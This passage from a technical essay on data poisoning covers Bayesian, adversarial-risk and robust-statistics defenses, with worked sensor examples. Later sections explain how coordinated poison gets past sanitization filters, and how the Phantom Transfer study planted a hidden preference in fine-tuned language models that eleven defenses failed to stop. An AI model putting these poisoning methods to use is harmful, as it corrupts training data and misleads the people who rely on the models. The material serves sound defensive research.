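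Suppose a successful attack causes the defender a loss of 100, and the filter causes a loss of 20 in clean data and staff time. Without the filter, her expected loss is 0.89 × 0.9 × 100, or about 80. With it, her expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 + 20, or 50, so she should install it. The filter would be worth installing as long as the loss it causes is below about 50.

A defender who ignored the attacker's ability to adapt would overvalue the filter. She would expect the same crude attacks as before, now succeeding one time in ten, and would estimate her remaining loss at about 9 instead of 30, which would make the filter seem worth 71.

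The example also shows the problem with treating the attacker's payoffs as known. If the defender were certain that V was 4.9, she would expect the filter to deter him completely and would value it at 90, but if she were certain that V was 5.1, she would expect him to switch to the stealthy attack and would value the filter at only 30. With uniform distributions that have these same averages, the filter's value barely changes, from 50.4 when V ranges from 0 to 9.8 to 49.6 when it ranges from 0 to 10.2. Rios Insua and colleagues cite work by Ekin and colleagues from 2019 for the general point that solutions based on single guesses about an opponent's preferences can be unstable, and that ARA's solutions tend to be less so.

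### What he thinks she thinks

When the attacker can see the defense, the defender has to guess only his payoffs and how likely he thinks he is to succeed. When he cannot see it, she also has to guess what he believes about it. That belief depends on how he thinks she makes decisions, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him, and so on without end. This regress arises with black-box attackers and with gray-box attackers who see her choice but lack some of her private information, such as her filter's cutoff.

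Rios Insua and colleagues advise the defender to continue until she reaches a level where she has no information to use, and to use a noninformative distribution there, meaning one that favors no value over another. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues suggest a shorter method for spam. The defender assumes that the attacker's estimate of the probability that a message is malicious is around her own, with a spread that she chooses.

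Where she stops can change the answer. Suppose the attacker in the example cannot see whether there is a filter and believes there is one with probability q. The crude attack then gives him an expected payoff of (0.9 − 0.8q)V − 1, and the stealthy one gives him (0.9 − 0.3q)V − 3.

If the attacker never considers a filter, q is 0, he makes the crude attack with probability 0.89, and the filter is worth 71 to the defender. But she might expect him to anticipate a filter. Suppose he thinks that she takes him for this naive attacker, and that the filter's cost to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He then expects her to install it if it costs less than 71, so his q is 0.71. At that value he often prefers the stealthy attack or none, and the filter is worth only 34 to her. If she expects him to follow this reasoning too, his q is 0.34, and he goes back to the crude attack.

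| What the defender assumes about q | p(crude) | p(stealthy) | Worth of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ignores the filter: q = 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 71 |
| He reasons one level further: q = 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 34 |
| He reasons two levels further: q = 0.34 | 0.84 | 0 | 67 |
| She has no idea: q uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 49 |

With further levels of reasoning, the value of the filter eventually alternates between about 38 and 67 instead of converging. If both sides knew all the distributions in the example, a Bayesian game would give 52, the only value that stays the same when the attacker expects the defender to act on it. The noninformative answer, 49, happens to be close to this.

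A defender whose filter costs 20 should install it at every level of reasoning, so the regress doesn't affect her decision. It matters only when the cost lies between the answers from different levels, as a cost of 50 would.

A defender who faces the same opponent repeatedly can learn how he reasons. Rios Insua and colleagues ran a repeated version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Two programs that learned without accounting for each other did not converge properly. When one instead predicted its opponent's moves from the frequency of past moves, it converged on the equilibrium it preferred. A defender who is unsure what kind of opponent she faces can also start with a prior over several models of him and update it after every move. However, a poisoner may attack only once, and the defender may never discover the attack.

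### Averaging over data with the poison undone

ARA can help a defender choose a filter before any attack, but she also needs to know what to do with training data that may already be poisoned. Rios Insua and colleagues give a formula for this in the preprint of their 2023 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*.

Let T′ be the training data she received, a a poisoning attack, and a⁻¹(T′) the data with that attack undone. Let ψ(y | x, T) be the expected utility of giving the answer y for an input x after computing the ordinary posterior from the data T. If she knew the attack, she would undo it and choose the y with the highest ψ(y | x, a⁻¹(T′)). Since she doesn't, she averages over the attacks she thinks possible and chooses the y that maximizes

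∫ ψ(y | x, a⁻¹(T′)) p(a | T′) da

The original formula has a second average, over attacks on the new input x, which drops out when the attacker poisons only the training data.

Five of the 100 sensor readings are at 8. Suppose the operator gives a probability of 0.9 that someone inserted those five and 0.1 that all the readings are genuine. Without the five, the posterior is centered at 0, and the probability that μ exceeds 0.3 is about 0.002. With all 100 readings, the posterior is centered at 0.4, and that probability is 0.84. Her overall probability that μ exceeds 0.3 is therefore 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.84, or about 0.09.

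If running a faulty machine is five times as bad as stopping a sound one, she should stop the machine when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/6. Her probability is below that, so she leaves it running, while an analyst who ignored the attacker would have stopped it. A filter would have forced her to either keep or drop the five readings, whereas the formula lets her account for both possibilities until she has to decide.

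The formula depends heavily on p(a | T′), the probability of each attack given the data she received. Simulating attackers does not produce this directly. An imaginary attacker starts from clean data T and picks his best attack, so the simulation gives p(a | T). The defender has to reverse it with Bayes' theorem. When each attack turns one clean dataset into one poisoned dataset, this gives

p(a | T′) is proportional to p(a | T) × p(T), where T = a⁻¹(T′)

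Here p(T) is the probability she would have given to the entire clean dataset before seeing any data. Rios Insua and colleagues say the step to p(a | T′) depends on the problem and do not carry it out for poisoning.

The calculation is large even for the sensor example. If the defender knew that the attacker had inserted exactly five of the 100 readings, but not which five, there would be about 75 million possible clean datasets. If he had inserted 15, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. An attacker who has seen the clean data chooses his poison based on it, so she would need to simulate his choice separately for each dataset.

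The calculation becomes much easier if the attacker draws his points from a distribution Q without looking at the clean data, as in Huber's model. Given the center and Q, each reading can then be handled separately. The result is the Bayesian filter's formula, except that the density q now comes from simulating the attacker's choices instead of from a guess.

With that filter, the probability that a reading at 2 was poison rose from 0.04 to 0.80 when the operator replaced her wide guess at q with one concentrated near 2. Suppose she thinks an attacker would plant readings that tightly around 2 if he wanted a shutdown, and around −2 if he wanted to hide a fault. If she considers the two aims equally likely, the probability is 0.66, and it reaches 0.80 only if she learns he wants a shutdown. Here the attacker's aims are evidence, but the result is only as reliable as her guess about how tightly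 he would place the readings.

### Attacks that cannot be undone

Rios Insua and colleagues assume that the attack is deterministic, meaning the same attack on the same data always has the same result. They also assume that it is invertible, so the defender can recover the clean data once she knows the attack.

The formula applies when the attacker inserted or duplicated records, because a defender who knew which ones could remove them. It does not cover strong contamination, in which the attacker replaces points. Overwriting a genuine reading with an 8 destroys the original, so any number of clean datasets could have led to the data the defender sees. Deletion also falls outside the formula. If the attacker removed the five lowest sensor readings, she could know at most that they were lower than the lowest one left. She would have to average over plausible values for the missing readings,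 which makes a⁻¹(T′) a distribution over datasets instead of a single dataset.

Later work by the same group drops both assumptions, but it deals with attacks on the inputs of a trained model. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) replaces the inverse with a search for possible originals. Given an altered input x′, the defender draws a clean input x at random from her model of clean data, draws its class, and simulates what an attacker would turn it into. She keeps x if the result matches x′ or comes close enough, and otherwise discards it. After many draws, she averages her decision over the possible originals she kept.

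This search needs a model of clean inputs, which Gallego and colleagues estimate from training data that they assume is clean. A defender against poisoning doesn't have such data. She would have to draw whole clean datasets from a model she has not yet learned, simulate an attack on each, and repeat until a result resembled the data she received. With 100 readings a match would be very rare, and with a million records she would have to compare summaries instead of the full datasets. A trusted set like DUTI's could supply a rough model of clean data, but it would have to be large enough to distinguish the candidates.

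Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, model the attack as a channel, a probability distribution over the altered inputs that each clean input might become. The channel can mix several known attack methods, each with uncertain settings. One of their two defenses is applied when the model is in use and infers the likely originals from the altered input. The other trains the model on simulated attacks on clean examples.

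The defense used during training assumes clean training data and prepares the model for later attacks, so it does not address poisoning. To make the other defense practical, Arce and colleagues assume that the altered inputs carry almost no information about the model's parameters. This is reasonable when a few inputs arrive after training on a large clean dataset. It cannot hold for poisoned training data, because the corrupted records help determine the parameters.

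### Experiments

None of the ARA papers discussed here tests a defense against poisoned training data. Rios Insua and colleagues present the poisoning formula, but their worked example covers evasion.

That example is the spam test mentioned earlier, in which the attacker adds one ordinary word to each spam message. ACRA, the method of Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, simulates attackers to estimate which original messages could have produced the one it receives. On the attacked mail, ACRA had an accuracy of 0.919 and missed 17.7% of the spam, while the undefended filter had an accuracy of 0.761 and missed 50%. ACRA did better on attacked mail than the undefended filter did on clean mail, where that filter missed 19% of the spam. Rios Insua and colleagues think that allowing for an attacker also keeps the model from overfitting, an effect other researchers had seen in different settings.

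The undefended filter's reported rejection rate for legitimate messages, 68%, looks like a misprint. The filter's overall error on clean mail is 11.4%, but the overall rate must lie between the error rates for spam, 19%, and legitimate mail. A rate of 6.8% for legitimate mail would fit. ACRA rejected 1.9% of legitimate messages, so it probably reduced that error by a factor of three or four, not 36, as the printed figures imply.

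The spam result depends on conditions that a poisoner removes. ACRA learned what spam and legitimate mail look like from clean training data, and the attacker altered only spam, so the defender could assume that legitimate messages were unaltered. The malware study by Gallego and colleagues has the same setup. Its undefended classifier fell from 69% accuracy to 42% when the attacker could change up to four of each program's 76 features. That drop shows how much damage evasion can do, but there is no equivalent figure for poisoning.

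Researchers who have applied decision analysis to corrupted data, as opposed to altered inputs, have mostly studied the problem from the attacker's side. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) concerns a defender who forecasts a website's traffic and uses the forecast to decide whether to advertise there. The attacker makes fake connections to the site so that she pays for an advertisement that isn't worth its price. Many patterns of fake traffic would change her decision, and he prefers some to others, so he also has a decision problem. To defend against him with ARA, she would need to solve his problem without knowing his preferences.

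*Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to applying ARA to poisoning. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states nobody can see, such as a machine that is either sound or failing, and produces observations that depend on the state. An analyst uses a batch of observations to infer the current state (filtering, in a different sense from removing suspect data), a past state (smoothing) or the most likely sequence of states (decoding). For each kind of inference, Caballero and colleagues use ARA to find manipulations that serve an attacker who is himself uncertain. Because the attacker corrupts the observations used for inference, this resembles poisoning more than the spam and malware tests do. But the paper uses ARA to help the attacker, and the defender appears only as the target.

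The group's more recent papers on poisoning Bayesian posteriors, including *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, are also about attacks. They assume a white-box attacker, so they leave out the uncertainty about the opponent that ARA was designed to handle. Naveiro and colleagues (2026) suggest that a defender could run the same attack on her own analysis to find out how easily someone could change her decision. She would learn what an attacker could do, but not the probability that he will do it, which the poisoning formula requires.

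## Does the defender need to know how much data is poisoned?

Several of the defenses described so far require a value for ε, which the defender does not know. If she guesses too low with TRIM, the filter that keeps the readings lying closest together, some planted readings can remain. When five of the 100 sensor readings are planted at 8, removing five leaves only chance error, typically about 0.10, but removing two leaves the shift of 0.24 from the earlier example. If the planted readings were at 8,000, removing two would leave a shift of 245.

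A guess that is too high does less harm than one that is too low, but it still increases the error. When TRIM removes 20 readings, the typical chance error rises to roughly 0.16, and when it removes 40, to roughly 0.26. TRIM keeps the tightest group it can find, and when the group is small, many groups near the middle are almost equally tight, so chance largely decides which one it keeps. An attacker can exploit this. In a large sample with 5% of the readings planted at 0.9, TRIM would be off by about 0.27 if set to remove 40%, but by about 0.06 if set to remove 5%.

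### Estimating the center without ε

The median can be computed without knowing ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Many better estimators for high-dimensional data do require ε, but *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to remove this requirement from almost any of them.

They start with an algorithm that takes an assumed contamination level β and guarantees an error of at most f(β), provided that the true level is no higher than β. The defender runs it at many levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gets these results:

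| Assumed level β | Estimate | Guaranteed error f(β) | Range for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 to 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Every range whose poisoning level is at or above the true one must contain the true center. The defender starts at the highest level and moves down as long as all the ranges so far share at least one point. The first three do, but the fourth does not overlap with them, so the true level must be above 5%. She then reports any point the first three share, such as 0.15.

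The defender's error is at most twice what she would have been guaranteed had she known the true poisoning level. If that level is 10%, both her estimate and the true center lie in the 10% range, so they are at most 0.4 apart. The same argument applies at 20%, using the 20% range. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule using only the estimates and their guarantees can ensure a factor below 2. A simpler version that needs only the distances between pairs of estimates has a factor of 3. Trying levels from 40% down to 1% in steps of a factor of 1.1 takes about 40 runs.

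The method fails when the defender knows neither ε nor the spread of the clean readings. Suppose 90% of the readings are exactly 0 and 10% are 21. The sensor may always read 0, with an attacker adding the rest, in which case the true mean is 0. Or all the readings may be genuine, in which case the true mean is 2.1. An algorithm given the spread in the first case, or ε in the second, could estimate the mean almost exactly, but no single estimate is close to both 0 and 2.1. Jain and colleagues also leave regression and gradient descent as open questions, so their result doesn't remove SEVER's need for ε.

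### Why the error bar widens

In the invented example, the defender knows that her error is at most twice f(true level), but she doesn't know whether the true level is 10%, 20% or 40%. Her estimate is accurate if the contamination is low, but she can't say whether it is good to within 0.4 or 1.6.

Statisticians usually report accuracy as a confidence interval, a range computed by a rule that captures the true value in, say, at least 95% of samples. With known ε, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give this one for a normal distribution with spread 1:

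median ± 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

For 10,000 readings, this is about ±0.16 if ε is 5%, ±0.06 if it is 1%, and ±0.035 if it is zero. A defender who knows only that ε is at most 5% wants an interval that is always valid and becomes short when the data are clean.

The defender can't learn much about the poisoned fraction, because poisoned data can look clean. Suppose her readings look like a normal sample centered at 0. They may all be clean, or 95% may be clean readings centered at 0.03, with poison filling in the difference. The attacker can make the mixture match the clean curve almost exactly at every value below about 1.7. Above that point, the readings centered at 0.03 are already slightly too numerous, and under Huber's model he can add readings but not remove any. The mixture therefore has 4.28% of its readings above that point, compared with 4.23% for a clean sample centered at 0.

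The defender needs about 4,400 readings to distinguish two clean sensors with centers 0 and 0.03 at a difference of two standard deviations, but about 350,000 to distinguish the clean sample from the poisoned one. If the centers differ by 0.015, she needs about 18,000 and nearly half a billion readings, respectively. An estimate of 0 is good in either case because it is wrong by at most 0.03, well within the error that 5% contamination allows. But the interval has to include 0.03 even when nobody has tampered with the data.

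Luo and Gao prove how the length of the best possible interval depends on the amount of data. With ε known, it is of order 1/√n + ε. With ε unknown but at most 5%, it is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

Even when ε is zero, halving the first term means raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 readings to a trillion.

Luo and Gao's interval for the center uses the tails of the data. If the true center were much higher than it seems, the clean readings alone would produce more high values than the defender sees, and the attacker could not have removed them. Each point in the tail therefore limits how far the center can be from its apparent position. Points further out give tighter limits, but a smaller amount of poison can spoil them. They combine the limits from all these points, so the interval adjusts to the amount of poison without the defender having to know it.

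The result describes growth rates and does not give a practical method. For 95% coverage, the formula needs more than 600 readings to work. With 10,000 clean readings it gives an interval of about ±0.62, and with a million about ±0.45. The defender would do better to assume the full 5% and use the median interval, which gives ±0.16 with 10,000 readings.

How much the defender loses by not knowing ε also depends on the shape of the clean distribution. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal, with a density that falls by the same factor for each unit of distance from its center. A mixture of 95% Laplace readings centered at 0.05 and 5% suitably chosen poison can exactly match a clean Laplace distribution centered at 0, so the interval would stop narrowing at some point even with unlimited clean data. The same is true of Student-t distributions. A defender who believes her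 clean data are heavy-tailed can still estimate the center well, but she cannot get a narrow interval unless she knows something about ε.

*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) shows that a proportion is easier to estimate from poisoned data when it is close to 0 or 1. If only 10 of 10,000 inspected items are marked faulty, an attacker who can only add records can't be hiding a high fault rate. If 5,000 are marked faulty and up to 5% of the records are poisoned, the clean rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 53%.

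Under strong contamination, the attacker can also remove data points, so the defender loses even the evidence from the tails. By replacing 5% of a clean sample centered at 0.125, the attacker can produce an exactly normal sample centered at 0. Luo and Gao conclude that in this case no interval does better than one that assumes the worst case.

Not knowing ε is still a problem when the attacker is weaker. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies an attacker who can change the quantity that some sensors measure but not the random noise in their readings. The estimate is still as accurate as it would be if the defender knew ε, but the confidence interval must be much wider. If the defender doesn't know the size of the noise either, the interval's width cannot shrink faster than n^(-1/8).

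When each reading has many measurements, a region for the center is also harder to compute without knowing ε. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, the best region shrinks about as slowly as in one dimension, but the construction that achieves this takes time exponential in the number of measurements d. For a broad class of algorithms, a region with a diameter of order 1/√m requires a number of samples that grows like d raised to a power proportional to m. Estimating the center itself without knowing ε does not have this computational difficulty.

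### Hölder–Bayes

A Bayesian would treat the poisoned fraction ε as another unknown and infer it from the data. Fujisawa and colleagues do this in Hölder–Bayes without modeling the poison. The ordinary approach fits the clean model p_θ to all the data. Hölder–Bayes instead fits (1 − ε)p_θ, whose total area is 1 − ε rather than 1, so it has to account for only that share of the points.

The fit uses the density-power loss, adjusted for the smaller area. Let S(θ) be the average of p_θ(yᵢ)^γ over the data, and let C(θ) be the value this average would have if every point came from the model. The loss is then

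H(θ, ε) = γ(1 − ε)^(1+γ) C(θ) − (1 + γ)(1 − ε)^γ S(θ)

and the joint posterior over both unknowns is proportional to

prior(θ, ε) × exp(−β n H(θ, ε))

For any θ, the value of ε that minimizes the loss is

1 − S(θ)/C(θ)

With γ = 0.5, each sensor reading contributes an amount proportional to exp(−y²/4), where y is its distance from the center. This exponential averages 0.816 over clean readings and is almost zero for a reading at 8. If five of the 100 readings are at 8, the average over all 100 is 5% below the clean average, so the estimate of ε is 0.05. The gamma-divergence posterior protects the center equally well but cannot estimate ε, because the factor 1 − ε cancels out of its loss.

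Hölder–Bayes also scores individual points. The analyst draws many pairs (θ, ε) from the posterior and, for each pair, flags the nε points (rounded to a whole number) that fit the model worst. A point's score is the share of draws in which it is flagged. Fujisawa and colleagues stress that the score is not the probability that the point is an outlier, because the method has no model of outliers.

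In addition to the bounded influence function, they prove four results for a fixed contamination fraction:

- The posterior's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most an amount of order 1/√n.
- The parameter values with the lowest loss may differ from the true ones, but the squared distance between them is at most a constant times ε times the tail overlap, which they measure as the average of p_θ^γ over the outlier distribution.
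- As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n.
- The shape of that normal distribution is close to what it would be at the true parameters, again if the tail overlap is small.

The second and fourth results also assume that the loss curves upwards strongly enough near its minimum.

The main simulations used 30 datasets of 1,000 points at each contamination level, up to 40%. One experiment placed the outliers around (5, 5) and centered the clean data at (0, 0), and the other was the regression with responses shifted by 6. The estimates of ε followed the true values closely. In the regression, the average estimate at 40% contamination was 0.399, and it varied between datasets by 0.016.

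The number of points to flag was less certain. In one dataset of 1,000 points with 200 outliers, the posterior mean was 207, but the 95% interval ran from 94 to 314. A defender who removed 94 points would leave in at least 106 outliers, and one who removed 314 would discard at least 114 clean points. On entirely clean data, the average estimates of ε were 0.061 and 0.035, probably because ε can't be negative, so any uncertainty pushes the average above zero. A defender who acted on these estimates would remove 35 to 61 clean points out of 1,000.

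Fujisawa and colleagues also corrupted three real regression datasets by adding about six standard deviations to a random 20% of the training responses. They removed the number of points the posterior suggested and refitted an ordinary model. On kin8nm, 97% of the removed points were corrupted and almost none of the corrupted points remained. The test error fell from 0.384 to 0.204, the same as with perfect knowledge of which points were corrupted. On California house prices, the method found all the corrupted points, but 17% of the points it removed were genuine. The average error fell from 1.57 to 1.00, while perfect knowledge gave 0.72, and the results varied greatly between the five random splits of the data. The estimated ε there was 0.24, which they interpret as the share of points that don't fit the model, which can include legitimate ones.

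### Poison that hides its own amount

All of these outliers were far from the clean data, where tail overlap is negligible. An attacker can choose otherwise. With the true θ and a large sample, the estimate of ε is

ε × (1 − tail overlap / C)

so the closer the poison is to the center, the less of it the method finds. The table shows the result for the sensor when 20% of a large sample is poison, γ is 0.5, and the true center is 0.

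| Poison at | Estimate of ε with the true center | Fitted center | Estimate of ε with the fitted center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0 |

Poisoned readings at 2 do the most damage to the center, and the method finds fewer than half of them. They also pull the fitted center towards themselves, which makes them look more ordinary. Poisoned readings less than 0.9 from the true center make the data fit the model better than clean data would. If the attacker draws his readings from the clean distribution, the method estimates that no data is poisoned no matter how many readings he adds, but these readings do not harm the center.

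Raising γ to 1 helps a little. With the true center, the estimate of ε rises from 0.11 to 0.16 for poison at 2, and from 0.01 to 0.03 for poison at 1. A defender would notice on a plot that 20% of her readings were exactly 2, but the attacker could scatter them. BayesClean, which also does not require ε, has the same weakness because nearby poison falls inside its band.

More data makes this worse, because the posterior narrows around the wrong answer. With 10,000 readings, 20% of them at 2, and β = 1, the posterior for ε is centered at 0.09 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the true value is seven standard deviations away. This is consistent with the theorems of Fujisawa and colleagues, which guarantee an answer near the truth only if the tail overlap is small. It also follows from Luo and Gao's result that a posterior whose width shrinks like 1/√n cannot give honest intervals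 against every attacker when ε is unknown.

### What a prior on ε can add

A prior on ε will not correct an estimate like this one. Suppose the defender correctly expects about 20% poison and gives ε a normal prior with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. With 10,000 readings, this prior moves the posterior mean only from 0.09 to 0.10. Under this loss, a good fit counts as evidence of clean data, and 10,000 readings provide enough of that evidence to outweigh the prior.

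When clean and poisoned data look alike, the answer depends on the defender's prior. Suppose 10,000 readings look like a clean normal sample centered at 0. They could also be 80% clean readings centered at 0.1 or −0.1 and 20% poison that hides the shift, and a sample of this size is barely enough to distinguish these cases. If the defender assigns a 4% probability to such an attack, split equally between the two directions, her 95% interval for the center is about ±0.026. If she assigns 10%, it is about ±0.10. Both intervals follow correctly from her beliefs, and the readings provide almost no evidence about which belief is right. Luo and Gao require an interval to hold for every ε and every Q, whereas hers holds on average over the situations she considers likely.

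A prior is most useful when it sets a firm upper limit on ε, the poisoned fraction. Luo and Gao show that not knowing ε widens the interval by only a constant factor if the defender knows that ε is at most about 1/√n, or 100 of 10,000 readings. She might know this because outsiders supplied only 100 of the readings and the rest came from instruments she controls. The median interval is then ±0.06, compared with ±0.16 for a 5% limit. She can't get the limit from the readings, and if the attacker has reached her own instruments, the interval may miss the true center.

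## Poison that resembles clean data

An attacker who plants readings close to the clean ones makes the defender underestimate how much of her data is poisoned. An attacker who expects her to handle outliers has no reason to plant any. This undermines one argument for robust methods, that limiting the influence of distant points works the same way for accidents and attacks.

### Twenty readings at 2

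Suppose the attacker controls 20 of the 100 sensor readings and sets them all to 2. The other 80 average 0, so the overall average is (80 × 0 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 0.4, the same as with five readings at 8.

The defender applies the Bayesian filter with the correct fraction, ε = 0.2, and the same wide guess at the poison as before. The clean and poison densities at 2 are still 0.054 and 0.039, so the probability that the reading is poison is

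(0.2 × 0.039) / (0.8 × 0.054 + 0.2 × 0.039) ≈ 0.15

The defender gave the reading a 0.20 probability of being poison before she saw its value, and seeing the value lowers that probability. The same happens with any reading within about 2.16 of the center, where the clean distribution has a higher density than the wide one.

A probability of 0.15 is still above 1/11, the threshold for dropping a reading when the defender thinks keeping a bad one is ten times as harmful as dropping a good one. She would drop all 20 planted readings if she knew the true center. But the poison has already moved the center she measures from to 0.4. The planted readings, at 2, are only 1.6 from there, which is within her cutoff of 1.67. She keeps them all and drops the clean readings below −1.27, which raises the average. If she repeats the procedure from each new average, her estimate settles near 0.66.

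The table compares the estimated centers. The true center is 0, and the probability rule uses the correct ε in each case.

| Method | Five readings at 8 | Twenty readings at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability rule | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Density-power loss, γ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The robust likelihoods work almost perfectly against poisoned readings far from the clean data but barely help against those close to it. The median does best against the close readings, but with 20% contamination the error floor is 0.32.

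Handling outliers does force the attacker to control four times as many readings to cause the same shift, which is hard if the readings come from many independent sources. It is easier in the industrial settings that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues considered for their stealthy attacks, where one security flaw can expose many devices.

### Attacks that break sanitization

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks designed to evade the filters. They trained linear classifiers on IMDB reviews, on the two image tasks for which Steinhardt and colleagues had computed certificates, and on the Enron spam data, the 4,137 emails that Diakonikolas and colleagues used to test SEVER. The attacker could add points equal to 3% of the clean training set, or 124 emails in the Enron data.

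The defender used one of five filters. Two measured how far a point lay from the center of its class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class centers. The other three scored a point by its loss, by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor, or by how far it lay outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, which would have removed all the poison if the poison had scored highest.

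The attacks got past all five filters. Even with the best filter, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, and from 1% to 8% in telling dogs from fish. Only the task of telling 1s from 7s, which had the strongest certificate, was almost unaffected. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could evade the filters. Those attackers had the same kind of access to the data but did not plan for a defense.

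The new attacks work because the attacker coordinates the planted points. Points planted close together have close neighbors, and a model trained on the whole group fits them well, so their loss is low. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as noise in a natural process.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, which a real attacker might not. When the defender trained with a different loss function, or stopped after one pass through the data, the filter based on loss reduced the damage considerably, but the other four filters did not.

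Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned several language models on about 52,000 everyday requests and short answers. Another language model had written the answers while favoring a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and the team had removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. The fine-tuned models still picked up the preference in nearly all cases. When asked to name a favorite, they named the target far more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did.

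None of the 11 defenses tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model with a full description of the attack, including its target, chose which answers to remove. In another, a language model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on examples of clean data and four kinds of poison identified the kind of data correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

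Each poisoned answer seems to carry very little evidence of tampering, but training adds up the evidence from all of them. Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to every one of 10,000 sensor readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best possible test for tampering on a single reading would be right 52% of the time, but the average of all the readings would be off by ten standard errors.

Most of the datasets in these experiments were entirely poison, so the attacker needed far more access than the 3% that Koh and colleagues allowed. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, so an attacker who could poison only a small part of the data would presumably achieve much less.

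### Deleting and repeating genuine records

An attacker can also poison data without creating false records, by deleting or repeating genuine ones. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes an attacker who moves a whole posterior towards one he prefers, while Naveiro and colleagues consider one who targets a single number or decision. The table lists their results on real data.

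| Data | Attacker's aim | Records changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Boston homes | Hide the effect of room count on price | 30 deleted or repeated (7%) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 16,560 Mexican businesses | Make small loans look profitable | 20 deleted or repeated (0.12%) | −4.71 | 6.28 |
| 152 soil samples from the Meuse river | Hide a link between flooding and zinc | 20 deleted (13%) | 0.42 | 0.05 |
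| 919 Minnesota homes | Avoid radon work on one new home | 7 deleted (0.76%) | 2,188 | 1,976 |

The first three pairs of numbers are posterior means of the effect. In the loan study, the 95% interval after the attack ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker who previously saw no reason to expand the program would now see one. In the soil study, the interval was entirely above zero before the attack and ran from −0.21 to 0.30 after it.

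The fourth pair is two values of an expected health cost, which a regulator compares with the 2,000 it costs to remove radon, a radioactive gas, from a new home in Lake County. She orders the work at 2,188 but not at 1,976. The attacker, perhaps a developer, could not change Lake County's own records, so he deleted records of homes in five other counties. This was enough to change her decision because the statistical model estimates each county partly from homes elsewhere. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close, and a clearer case would take more deletions.

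An attacker might also want an analysis to look inconclusive. In simulated data, Naveiro and colleagues increased the posterior variance of one effect more than tenfold while its mean stayed close to the original value.

Both papers assume a white-box attacker, who in the radon case also knows the regulator's costs. An attacker may need to know less than this. When Carreau and colleagues reran the Boston attack with a different prior, it deleted and repeated records similar to those in the original attack, so an attacker who guesses the prior could do nearly as well.

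### Why no single record looks wrong

Every record that survives a deletion attack is genuine, so a filter that scores records one by one has no fake records to find. The deleted soil sites lay all along the river and included both often-flooded and seldom-flooded places, so they were not simply the extreme ones. When Naveiro and colleagues instead deleted the 20 sites that individually gave the most support for a flooding effect, the estimate moved much less.

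In the sensor example, an attacker can make the poisoning harder to detect by doing less damage. Deleting the five lowest of 100 clean readings moves the average by 0.105 but leaves almost nothing below −1.6, which a defender who knows the clean distribution would expect in only about one sample in 200. Deleting five readings near −1 moves the average by 0.053 and leaves about nine or ten readings between −1.3 and −0.7, where she expects about 14. A shortfall of that size is common in clean data.

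Huber's model does not cover deletion, because its attacker can only add points. At every value, the mixture keeps at least 1 − ε times the clean density. Deleting the lowest 5% of a large sample leaves zero density there, which no Q and no ε below 1 can produce. Repeated records fit the model because they are added points. Guarantees under strong contamination cover both deletion and repeated records. Deleting the five lowest readings moves the median by only about 0.06.

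Whether a robust likelihood helps depends on which records the attacker removes. The records removed in the loan study must have been extreme. If the trial split the businesses evenly, a shift of 11 from 20 records means that those records lay on average about 4,500 from their group's mean, while the final interval implies a spread of only about 200. A heavy-tailed likelihood would already have given such records little weight, so deleting or repeating them would probably have changed little. In the Boston data, the attacker deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. Those houses follow the true pattern, so a robust likelihood would give them close to full weight, and deleting them would still distort the result.

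### The same calculation as an audit

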